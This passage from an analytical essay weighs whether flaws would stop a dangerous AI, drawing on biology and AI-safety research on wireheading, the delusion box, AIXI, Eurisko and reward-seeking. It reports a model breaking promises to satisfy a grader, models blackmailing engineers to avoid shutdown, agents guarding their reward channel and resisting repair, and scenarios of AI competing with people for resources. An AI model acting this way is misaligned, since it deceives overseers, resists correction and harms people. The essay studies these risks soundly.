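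A trade-off may be worthwhile if it weakens only an ability that no longer matters. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that a greater capacity for abstract symbols could benefit people today even if it left less of the brain for smell or finding landmarks. Trade-offs therefore give only limited support to scepticism about dangerous AI. Large harm seems to require planning, a steady aim and either one very strong ability or a great many copies. An AI would be no less dangerous if strengthening these made it worse at poetry.

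### How bodies contain changes and disturbances

If every genetic change affected the whole body, evolution could hardly have improved complex animals. Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg's *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996) explains how modularity reduces this problem. One gene often influences several traits, but in a modular body most of its effects stay within one group of traits that serve the same function. A change to the jaw, for example, usually doesn't affect the legs.

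A rough calculation shows how much more likely a mutation is to be useful when it affects fewer traits. Suppose a random mutation is equally likely to improve or harm each trait it affects, independently of the others, and is useful only if it harms none. A mutation that affects ten traits then has about one chance in a thousand of being useful, while one that affects two has one chance in four.

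Bodies may have become modular partly because connections take resources to build and maintain. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of small networks that had to recognise patterns in the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. Networks selected only for correct answers evolved tangled connections. When each connection also lowered a network's score, the networks became much more modular, often with separate parts for the two halves, and they adapted faster to new tasks.

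This supports the sceptic, because ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for long or tangled connections, whereas a body has to spend energy and material on nerves. Changing one ability in a trained network may therefore disturb others more than it would in a brain. But the same simulation suggests a remedy, which is for developers to add a penalty for connections. The networks in the study were also tiny, and a brain is only partly modular, as the mice with extra NR2B show.

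Hiroaki Kitano's *Biological Robustness* (2004) describes how organisms keep working when something goes wrong. Feedback corrects deviations, modules stop damage from spreading, and different mechanisms can do the same job. A yeast cell, for example, can get energy by using oxygen or by fermenting sugar without it. In good laboratory conditions, about four-fifths of yeast genes can each be deleted on their own without killing the cell. Different mechanisms also give some protection against a single cause disabling them all, which Ariane 5's identical navigation units did not.

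Kitano also argued that robustness to common disturbances tends to bring fragility to rare ones. Feedback shows how. Take a simplified body that is one degree too hot and removes 90% of the excess every minute. After a minute, only a tenth of a degree remains. Now let each correction respond to the temperature two minutes earlier:

excess next minute = excess now − 0.9 × excess two minutes ago.

Strong correction works very well until something unusual happens to the signal it relies on. When the signal is delayed, the body keeps cooling itself after it is cool enough, then overcorrects the other way. After six minutes it is 1.8 degrees too cold, after ten it is 3 degrees too hot, and the swings keep growing. If it corrected only 30% of the excess, it would deal with heat more slowly, but its temperature would settle despite the delay.

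Type 2 diabetes is one of Kitano's examples from medicine. Human metabolism is good at getting people through hunger and infection, which were common in the past, but copes badly with constant food and little exercise. Kitano made a similar point by comparing an airliner with the Wright brothers' plane. The airliner's automatic controls handle turbulence far better, but a complete electrical failure can disable them and would not have affected the Wrights' plane.

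For premise 3, this means a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how a system will do under extraordinary ones. An AI agent that recovers from every common software error might still fail badly at something its training never included, and people trying to stop it could look for that weakness. But the same is true of a society. Its police, banks and power companies have adapted to storms, fraud and ordinary crime, but none of them has had to deal with a capable AI working against them.

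### Humans as a flawed but powerful case

Human beings are the best evidence about how much integration an agent needs to be powerful, because they dominate the planet despite being poorly integrated. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman showed how inconsistent people's choices can be. They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% of one group chose it over a gamble. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would certainly die under it.

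McGrath and colleagues estimated in 2023, from surveys in 29 countries, that about half of all people develop a mental disorder by age 75. People's abilities are also uneven, and a superb mathematician may be hopeless with money. Few people would expect a proposed machine with these faults to take over anything.

Yet people and their livestock now weigh more than twenty times as much as all wild mammals together, according to estimates by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018). Better brains can't explain most of this. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but people began farming only around 12,000 years ago, with brains much like those of their ancestors. Over that time, the amount people could learn from one another had grown.

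Herrmann and colleagues (2007) compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. The children were much better than the chimpanzees at the skills that give access to other people's knowledge, but they were not cleverer in general. Because the children had already spent two years among people, we can't tell from this experiment how much of their advantage was innate and how much was learned.

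The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example of what happens without that knowledge in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers learned to eat nardoo, a local fern, but apparently not how to prepare it safely, and they grew weaker although they had plenty of it. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

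People therefore need surprisingly little internal consistency to be powerful as a group. They have to stay alive, learn from others and cooperate. Much of the rest comes from the group, which keeps methods that succeed even when nobody knows why, and whose members notice some of each other's mistakes. This is strong evidence against any version of the integration argument in which an agent must be free of serious flaws before it can do much.

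Human history is weaker evidence about a single AI with a plan. Nobody planned human dominance. It took thousands of generations, many groups failed, and other animals couldn't understand what was happening or organise against it. People could understand and organise against an AI that tried to take control from them. Human history does suggest that a population of AI systems could gain enormous power without a shared aim, as people did, but there would probably be more time to respond in that case.

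Individual people can also cause harm on a huge scale when an institution carries out their orders. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was based on badly mistaken ideas about farming and industry, and the resulting famine killed tens of millions of people. Mao didn't need to be good at everything, because the Chinese state supplied the labor, communications and persistence. An AI wouldn't need a flawless mind to cause harm this way, but it would need similar access to other people's work, which would be hard to get.

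Language models begin with some of the advantages that culture gave people. They learn from an enormous written record, and one copy can pass what it discovers to another in seconds. But copies of one model may lack the variety of experience that helps a group of people catch errors.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some biological limits hardly apply to AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, while developers can add more chips or build a larger network. As in the square-root example, the added capacity can let several abilities improve together. Budgets still limit model size, so developers still face trade-offs. Neural networks also have a version of the mice's problem. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen showed that a network trained on one set of facts and then on another could lose most of the first. Mixing old examples with the new ones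 greatly reduces the loss, but developers have to know which abilities they want to keep.

Foresight gives AI developers only a partial advantage over evolution. They can plan backwards from a goal, discard a bad design and start again, none of which evolution can do, but they can plan only for problems they have thought of. Training itself has no more foresight than evolution, because each step in a training run only reduces the current error.

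Copying spreads improvements far faster than breeding, in which a useful mutation takes many generations to reach a whole species. Copying also spreads weaknesses, as it did with the Gros Michel banana. The plants were clones, so they were all vulnerable to Panama disease, which is caused by a soil fungus. By the 1960s, the disease had destroyed so many plantations that exporters switched to another variety.

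The sceptic's best biological argument is that animals have been tested far longer than any AI agent. Every living animal descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, in the real world, over billions of years. Most lines didn't last, and more than 99% of all the species that ever existed are probably extinct. Living animals therefore show that strong parts can work together, but not that this is easy, because the failures have died out. An AI agent has at most a few years of experience, much of it in artificial environments.

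Even long testing covers only the conditions that arise during the test. Humans evolved in small groups of foragers, and people with the same brains have since run steelworks and flown to the Moon. Abilities can therefore carry over to conditions very far from the ones that shaped them, which counts against titotal's expectation that hidden flaws would stop an AI once it attempted something new. Motivation has carried over less reliably. Bostrom and Sandberg mention heroin and crack cocaine, which act directly on the brain's reward system. That system evolved over hundreds of millions of years without exposure to refined drugs. People differ in how strongly they react to such drugs, so addiction ruins some lives but leaves the population intact. Identical copies of an AI might lack the variation that provides this protection.

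## Ways a goal-directed system can defeat itself

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that switched on a brief current. When the electrode stimulated certain parts of the brain's reward system, such as the septal area, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, in one case thousands of times in twelve hours, although it brought them no food or water.

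*Wireheading*, a name that recalls those electrodes, means manipulating one's own reward signal or senses instead of changing the outcome they normally track. The household robot that pointed its camera at a clean wall was wireheading. This seems like ideal support for premise 4, that systems which fall short fail early and visibly. Wireheading undermines motivation, which directs every other ability, and a smarter system has more ways to reach its own reward signal.

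### Rats that starved and rats that did not

In an experiment that Olds published in 1958, a rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed a lever for current about 2,000 times an hour for a whole day, slept, and started again. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats two levers for one hour a day, one for current and one for food, and the rats got no other food. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour pressing for current that they starved, while those with electrodes in the septal area kept pressing for food.

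A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had given rats both food and stimulation around the clock for up to three weeks. Those rats settled into a routine of pressing for stimulation, eating and sleeping, and maintained their weight. So wireheading killed rats only when the signal was very strong and they had little time for anything else. The starving rats also couldn't plan, because a rat that could work out how to get the most stimulation over its lifetime would have eaten first.

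### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examined what agents that can plan would do with such a shortcut. Its *delusion box* stands for any way an agent can change its own observations before it receives them.

1. The agent chooses an action with two parts, an instruction for the outside world and a program for the box.
2. The outside world responds to the instruction with an observation.
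3. The box runs the program on that observation, and the agent receives only the result.

Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents that reason equally well but value different things. Each agent's observations pass through a "delusion box", which runs a program that can alter them. At first the program changes nothing, but once the agent has learned that the box probably exists, it can replace the program with any other.

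| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward from 0 to 1 that comes with each observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | Replaces what it sees with signs of success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Replaces what it sees with a simple pattern |
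| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many theories of the world as it can | Avoids constant use of it |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r the average reward it can earn honestly when there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. To be as generous as possible to honest work, suppose it would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box. It is then worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

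P > 1 ÷ (2 − r).

The agent switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.5 on average, or 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. A higher average reward for honest work can delay the switch, but it can't prevent it unless honest work already earns the maximum.

The goal-seeking agent is even easier to tempt, because in this model each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal and three to fake the evidence. Real success is worth 1/1,024 and faked success 1/8, so the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance the box exists.

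The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from observations that it wrote itself, since they contain no information about the outside world. Ring and Orseau concluded that this kind of agent may be the best basis for general AI. That is doubtful if the aim is safety, because an agent that values only information has no reason to spare people who get in the way of an experiment.

Using the box harms some agents more than others. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see, so they blind themselves. The reward-seeking agent changes only one number, so it can still see and reason as well as before.

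Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by storing their code in the outside world, which could alter it. In the simplified case they analysed, any change to a reward-seeking agent's code turns it into a program that sets the reward to 0. Once the agent has set its reward to 1, its best strategy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The goal-seeking agent might look for somewhere safe before it starts deluding itself, and Ring and Orseau suggested that it could find safety by hiding, by negotiating or "by eliminating threats".

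### An agent that cannot picture its own end

These agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The encyclopedia entry *Delusion Box* notes that Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would take control of its own reward channel.

AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

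Each of these programs takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations as output. None of them contains AIXI, because no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation. AIXI can therefore predict that a falling anvil will flatten a metal case, but it has no theory in which the case holds the computer making the prediction. In all its theories, AIXI keeps acting after the anvil lands. Researchers call this the *anvil problem*, because AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens.

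AIXI could learn from experience that small injuries lead to low rewards, but it can't learn from its own destruction. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2018) treats this problem as one of several that arise because a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it can't model the world completely, and the world can damage or rewrite the agent.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) offers a partial solution. AIXI considers some programs that stop without producing another observation, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. If we read the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, and count death as zero reward from then on, AIXI can seek or avoid death, but which it does depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If rewards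 run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death and AIXI avoids it. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, AIXI seeks death, although its ranking of everything that can happen while it is alive stays the same.

A change that looks harmless can thus make an ideal reasoner destroy itself. But current AI systems don't share AIXI's particular blind spot. Language models learn from text that contains many descriptions of computers being switched off. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to prevent their own shutdown.

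### Eurisko's parasites

*Embedded Agency* also discusses agents whose parts pursue aims of their own. Douglas Lenat met this problem decades earlier with Eurisko, a program whose rules of thumb could write new rules and revise old ones. Each rule had a worth rating that rose when the rule contributed to a discovery.

In *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat describes how one of the first rules that Eurisko wrote quickly reached nearly the highest possible rating. Nobody could see what was so good about it. Whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture, the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could rewrite the program, so they could also have rewritten any ordinary safeguard against this. Lenat finally moved some of the code to a protected level that the rules couldn't change.

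Another new rule was that all machine-written rules were terrible and should be deleted. This rule was also machine-written, and Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which stopped the deletions.

These are real cases of the self-defeat that sceptics expect, and they came from Eurisko's access to its own code, which was meant to make it powerful. Eurisko needed a person to repair it, but these failures did not cripple it. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat used it to design fleets for a national tournament in a space-combat game, and won both times. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko the rest.

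### Would a capable agent protect itself?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would try to prevent failures like the credit-stealing rule, because an agent judges possible futures by its current goals. Suppose a robot values clean floors and considers rewiring itself to value a high sensor reading instead. It predicts that the floors would stay dirty, which is bad by its current goal, so it leaves that goal alone. The robot also has a reason to protect itself, because it can't clean if someone switches it off, and to gather resources, because most goals are easier to reach with more of them.

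The argument works only if the robot's goal is clean floors. Suppose cleaning would leave nine of ten floors clean, while tampering with the sensor would leave none clean but produce a reading of ten. A robot that ranks futures by the number of clean floors will clean, and one that ranks them by the reading will tamper. The two robots can be equally intelligent and agree about every fact, including what their designers wanted.

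Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goals over its model of the world instead of over its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading but notes that the agent needs an accurate model. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This failure is much simpler than wireheading, and good motivation doesn't prevent it.

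In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the cognitive scientist Richard Loosemore objects to a scenario in which an AI that has to make people happy decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, although its programmers protest that this is not what they meant. He argues that such an AI would know its reasoning can go wrong and would have overwhelming evidence that the drip plan resulted from a programming error, yet it would have to treat its conclusion as beyond question.

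Loosemore argues that an AI with such a basic contradiction in its design could not be superintelligent. If it ignored inconvenient evidence here, it had probably done so throughout its development, and would never have become clever enough to be dangerous. More likely, it would notice that its design was unstable and recommend a new one. Loosemore expects the new design to resemble a brain or a neural network, in which many weak considerations temper one another and no single conclusion is final.

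The usual reply, which Rob Bensinger gave in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013), is that there is no contradiction. A goal isn't a conclusion that the AI might have got wrong. The nanny can know that its programmers meant something else, just as a person who uses contraception can know what evolution selected sex for. That knowledge changes the nanny's plans only if its motivation gives weight to what the programmers intended.

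Loosemore's point about development is harder to dismiss. An AI that ignored evidence in general would be incompetent, and training would correct it or its developers would give up on it. But, as titotal pointed out, training mainly removes flaws that hurt performance. A false belief about how a program works lowers an agent's score on almost any programming task, while a wrong aim lowers the score only when the scorer can detect the difference. An agent can therefore become very good at reasoning and keep a bad aim. A contradiction also doesn't always stop a mind from functioning. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects reversed their choices when the wording changed, but they could presumably still manage their daily lives.

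Loosemore also discusses a safeguard Yudkowsky had considered, in which the AI must check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky feared that the AI would rewire the programmers' brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't first check whether it may do the rewiring, and says designers could easily rank efficiency below such checks. That is a fair criticism of a scenario in which the AI skips the check to save effort, but it doesn't solve the problem of a badly defined check. If the AI is motivated to hear the word "yes" rather than to have the programmers' real approval, it could get what it wants by tampering with the programmers, as it could with any other sensor.

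### Why a wirehead might still be dangerous

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider what a very capable agent would do once it controlled its own reward. They imagine a box that displays how good the state of the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

Everything the agent has experienced fits both the theory that its reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that it depends on the number the camera records. A good scientist would think of both and look for an easy test, such as holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. The card produces the reward, and from then on the state of the world matters to the agent only because it affects whether the camera will keep recording a 1.

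People might take the card away, repair the camera or cut the power. Suppose the chance of this is 1% each day, and the agent could reduce it to 0.1% by guarding the camera. If the agent cares only about tomorrow's reward, guarding raises its expected reward from 0.99 to 0.999, which is hardly worth the effort. If it cares about the next thousand days, guarding raises the expected total from about 99 to about 632. Its reward is already at the maximum in every other respect, so it has no better use for its abilities. Cohen and colleagues argue that more energy could always make the agent a little more secure, so it would end up competing with people for energy that they need to grow food.

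A wireheading agent is therefore more dangerous if it cares about the distant future. If it cares only about the next moment, it is more like the starving rats. One of the safeguards Cohen and colleagues discuss is limiting how far into the future an agent cares about.

The conclusion that a catastrophe would be likely depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming theories, lose little by testing them, and have no strong built-in preference for the theory about the box. It must also be able to beat people in a contest if winning is possible at all. A supporter of the integration argument should challenge this last assumption, because it presupposes the robust planning that premises 1 to 3 call into question. But wireheading itself would not count as self-defeat, because an agent guarding a card in front of a camera is doing very well by its own standard,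 even though its designers would consider it a complete failure. It also has a reason to resist anyone who comes to fix it.

### What reinforcement learning puts into language models

All of this concerns agents that value reward, but training by reward doesn't necessarily produce such an agent. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a reward, which could be a habit, an interest in solving puzzles or a wish to help.

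Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would bring a high reward and acting on that. In a famous case of reward hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. It had no concept of reward, so it wasn't reward-seeking. In the opposite case, a model considers cheating on a programming test and does the work properly only because it decides that a grader would probably catch it cheating.

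Behaviour alone often can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-meaning one, because the two can act identically. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what a model believes about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in two sets. In one, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, while in the other set these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each set and then had both copies write code. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that its style follows the grader's supposed preference. Including leadership's conflicting preference matters because a helpful model that had read only about the grader might adopt the grader's preferred style on the assumption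 that users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so a better ability to absorb documents does not fully explain the shift. The trend was weaker and the evidence mixed on two of the four tasks they examined most closely.

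The model also faces a conflict between honesty and success. In one task, it has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can then finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

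The late version was more honest than the other when it believed honesty was to its advantage, and much less honest when it believed it wasn't. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the model recalls that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that an honest answer would fail the automated tests, makes the promise, and breaks it.

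This behaviour counts against Loosemore's argument. A language model is a neural network that weighs many considerations at once, which makes it far closer to the design he favoured than to a rigid logic engine. This model recalled what its developers wanted and identified the conflict, but acted against their wishes anyway. It did not treat the conflict as a defect to repair.

The evidence for a rising trend comes from one company's training run. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo probably went through much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the results may be compatible. Højmark and colleagues did find a similar difference in two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised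 the average shift towards the grader's preference on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

There is a theoretical reason to expect the trend to continue. Suppose each training environment has its own trick, and a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use that trick as to work out what the grader will reward, a habit that helps in every environment. Each round of training multiplies the weight of that environment's trick by 1.01 and the weight of the habit by 1.008. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the trick is about 7,000 times as likely as the habit. If training spreads the same 1,000 rounds over 100 environments, it reinforces each trick in only ten rounds but the habit in all 1,000, so the habit ends up more than twice as likely as any of the tricks.

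*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking wins out if training is varied enough, even when it starts out very unlikely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

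This complicates the reply to titotal that varied training will remove the flaws that matter. Such training may also replace narrow habits with a single motive that the developers didn't intend. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current misbehaviour, such as writing code that passes only the known tests, is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an effort to score well.

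None of these models has seized control of its grader, which is what Cohen and colleagues feared, and trying to please a grader is far from that. However, the models in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* often learned to exploit flaws in four artificial environments, one of which allowed them to tamper with their reward. A reward-seeker that escaped from its developers might also defeat itself in a way that none of the theories describes. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, its behaviour has nothing to track. It might stop, drift, or behave as if someone were still scoring it.

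### How far good motives carry over

Developers also train models directly to have good aims, and the results depend heavily on the training method. In a test using fictional dilemmas that led some models to blackmail, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test.

Kutasov and colleagues tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model on cases much like those in a test for misbehaviour, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. It also helped to train models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well.

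The documents a model is trained on first can even determine what it learns from the same later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed different sets of principles, then gave them the same training in good behaviour, and the models ended up with different values.

A perfect score on a blackmail test is welcome, but a reward-seeker that recognised the test would get one too. The broader record is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions cases in which AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

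A bad motive might also carry over poorly to new tasks. A model that prioritises satisfying the grader in coding tasks might not pursue reward, or anything else, through months of unfamiliar work, and agents do sometimes break down during long tasks. That would be somewhat reassuring, but developers would know no more than they do now about what the model was pursuing in those months. The theory of reward-seeking also predicts that bad motives will spread more widely as training becomes more varied, and developers are making it more varied to build agents that can handle long, unfamiliar tasks.

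## Whether more capable systems are less coherent

Training tends to remove flaws that hurt performance, which weakens titotal's argument that an advanced AI's flaws would stop it. The argument would avoid this problem if greater ability brought new flaws. One such flaw could be a loss of *coherence*, the degree to which a system's behaviour serves one consistent set of goals. If coherence fell as ability rose, advances in AI would make self-defeat more likely.

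Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, proposed in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that more capable systems are less coherent. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, he argued, yet they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. He also observed that when language models misbehave, they are hardly ever pursuing a clear goal of their own. More often they do something badly thought out that slightly different wording in the prompt would have changed. More generally, he argued that having everything a system does serve one goal is a very strict requirement, which gets harder to meet as the system becomes more complex.

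He also expected this to produce the warnings in premise 4, because an incoherent AI would be obviously incoherent at every stage of its development, while a perfectly coherent AI with a bad goal might cooperate until it turned on people.

### A survey of 60 entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, with one scientist each covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five scientists, including the one who had listed organisms, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody judged both qualities or knew the hypothesis, and each rater started from a different random order.

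The second group tended to give lower coherence ratings to entities that the first group had rated as more intelligent. This held separately for living creatures (including people), organisations and machine-learning models. The second group also rated the models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this gap, since a species keeps extra intelligence only if its members use it.

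There were only eleven raters, all from one professional circle, and they disagreed widely about coherence, although they largely agreed about intelligence. They may have been answering different questions, because the instructions described coherence in three ways, including how well a single fixed goal explains the entity's behaviour and how far it avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A thermostat does well on both because it does so little, even though it will heat a room all day with the window open. Sohl-Dickstein himself pointed out that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand less of what crows do.

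The result for organisations could also come from how people choose examples. Suppose half of all organisations are clever and half are well run, with no connection between the two, and that people only think of organisations with at least one of these qualities. Half of the clever organisations on their list will be well run, but so will all of the ones that aren't clever. Cleverness and coherence will then seem to conflict.

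### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements instead of opinions. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was a co-author. The study divides a model's error into *bias*, which stays the same when the model tries again, and *variance*, which changes from one try to the next.

Suppose one kitchen scale always shows 110 grams for a 100-gram weight, while another shows 90 grams half the time and 110 the other half. The average squared error is 100 for both. For the first scale it is all bias, because the average reading is 10 grams too high. For the second it is all variance, because the average reading is exactly right. In general,

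error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues defined

incoherence = variance ÷ error.

An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes follow no pattern. Hägele and colleagues later renamed the ratio *error-incoherence*, because it describes only a model's mistakes.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, its error is 100 and its incoherence is 40%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8, its error is only 10, but its incoherence is 80%.

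### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which were among the leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. The tests included hard science questions (GPQA), questions from many school and university subjects (MMLU), 500 real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) and questionnaires on safety topics, such as whether a model would object to being switched off. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times.

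In every task, incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length were much more incoherent, although accuracy differed only slightly. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning through the models' settings, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that extra reasoning does not itself make a model's answers less coherent, and that unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the question.

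*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long argument can make any of the possible answers look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one or two. The pattern would then come from the questions and tell us little about the models.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest. Larger Gemma 3 models from Google were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models from Meta were not. The length of a model's reasoning predicted incoherence better than its size did.

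In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million adjustable numbers, and each had to take 2,048 steps using its own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. For the integration argument, this would mean good motivation arrives before robust execution. But the small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different objective, so the experiment shows little about networks that could follow it but have learned to aim somewhere else.

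Averaging E answers reduces incoherence because it divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers found this when they drew 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged up to 32 at a time. In the example of the larger model, with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 8, averaging four answers lowers incoherence from 80% to 50%, and averaging 32 lowers it to 11%. Like voting among copies, averaging doesn't correct a mistake that all the answers share. Averaging is also hard to do with actions, because an agent can compare many plans before it chooses one but can't average several attempts at something irreversible.

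### Does high incoherence make an AI safer?

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the ratio doesn't measure danger. An AI with a variance of 0.001 and a bias term of 0.000001 would have an incoherence of 99.9%, although it would almost never fail. A broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that high incoherence was still better, because any wrong goal the AI pursued would vary between copies and over time. That would help if the remaining errors were about goals, but if they were typing mistakes, the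 AI could still have any goal, including a wrong one shared by every copy.

Tests like these mostly measure what a model can do, so we can seldom tell from a wrong answer what it is trying to achieve. A model that hid a bad aim and answered correctly would add nothing to bias or variance. The same author argued that a deceptive model fits the framework because it would consistently cause something people don't want. But the bias would show up only after the model had acted.

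Varied behaviour can also come from a consistent aim. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. Someone who pooled equal numbers of both cases would see the model break its promise about half the time, apparently at random. A capable agent sometimes even has to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose at random.

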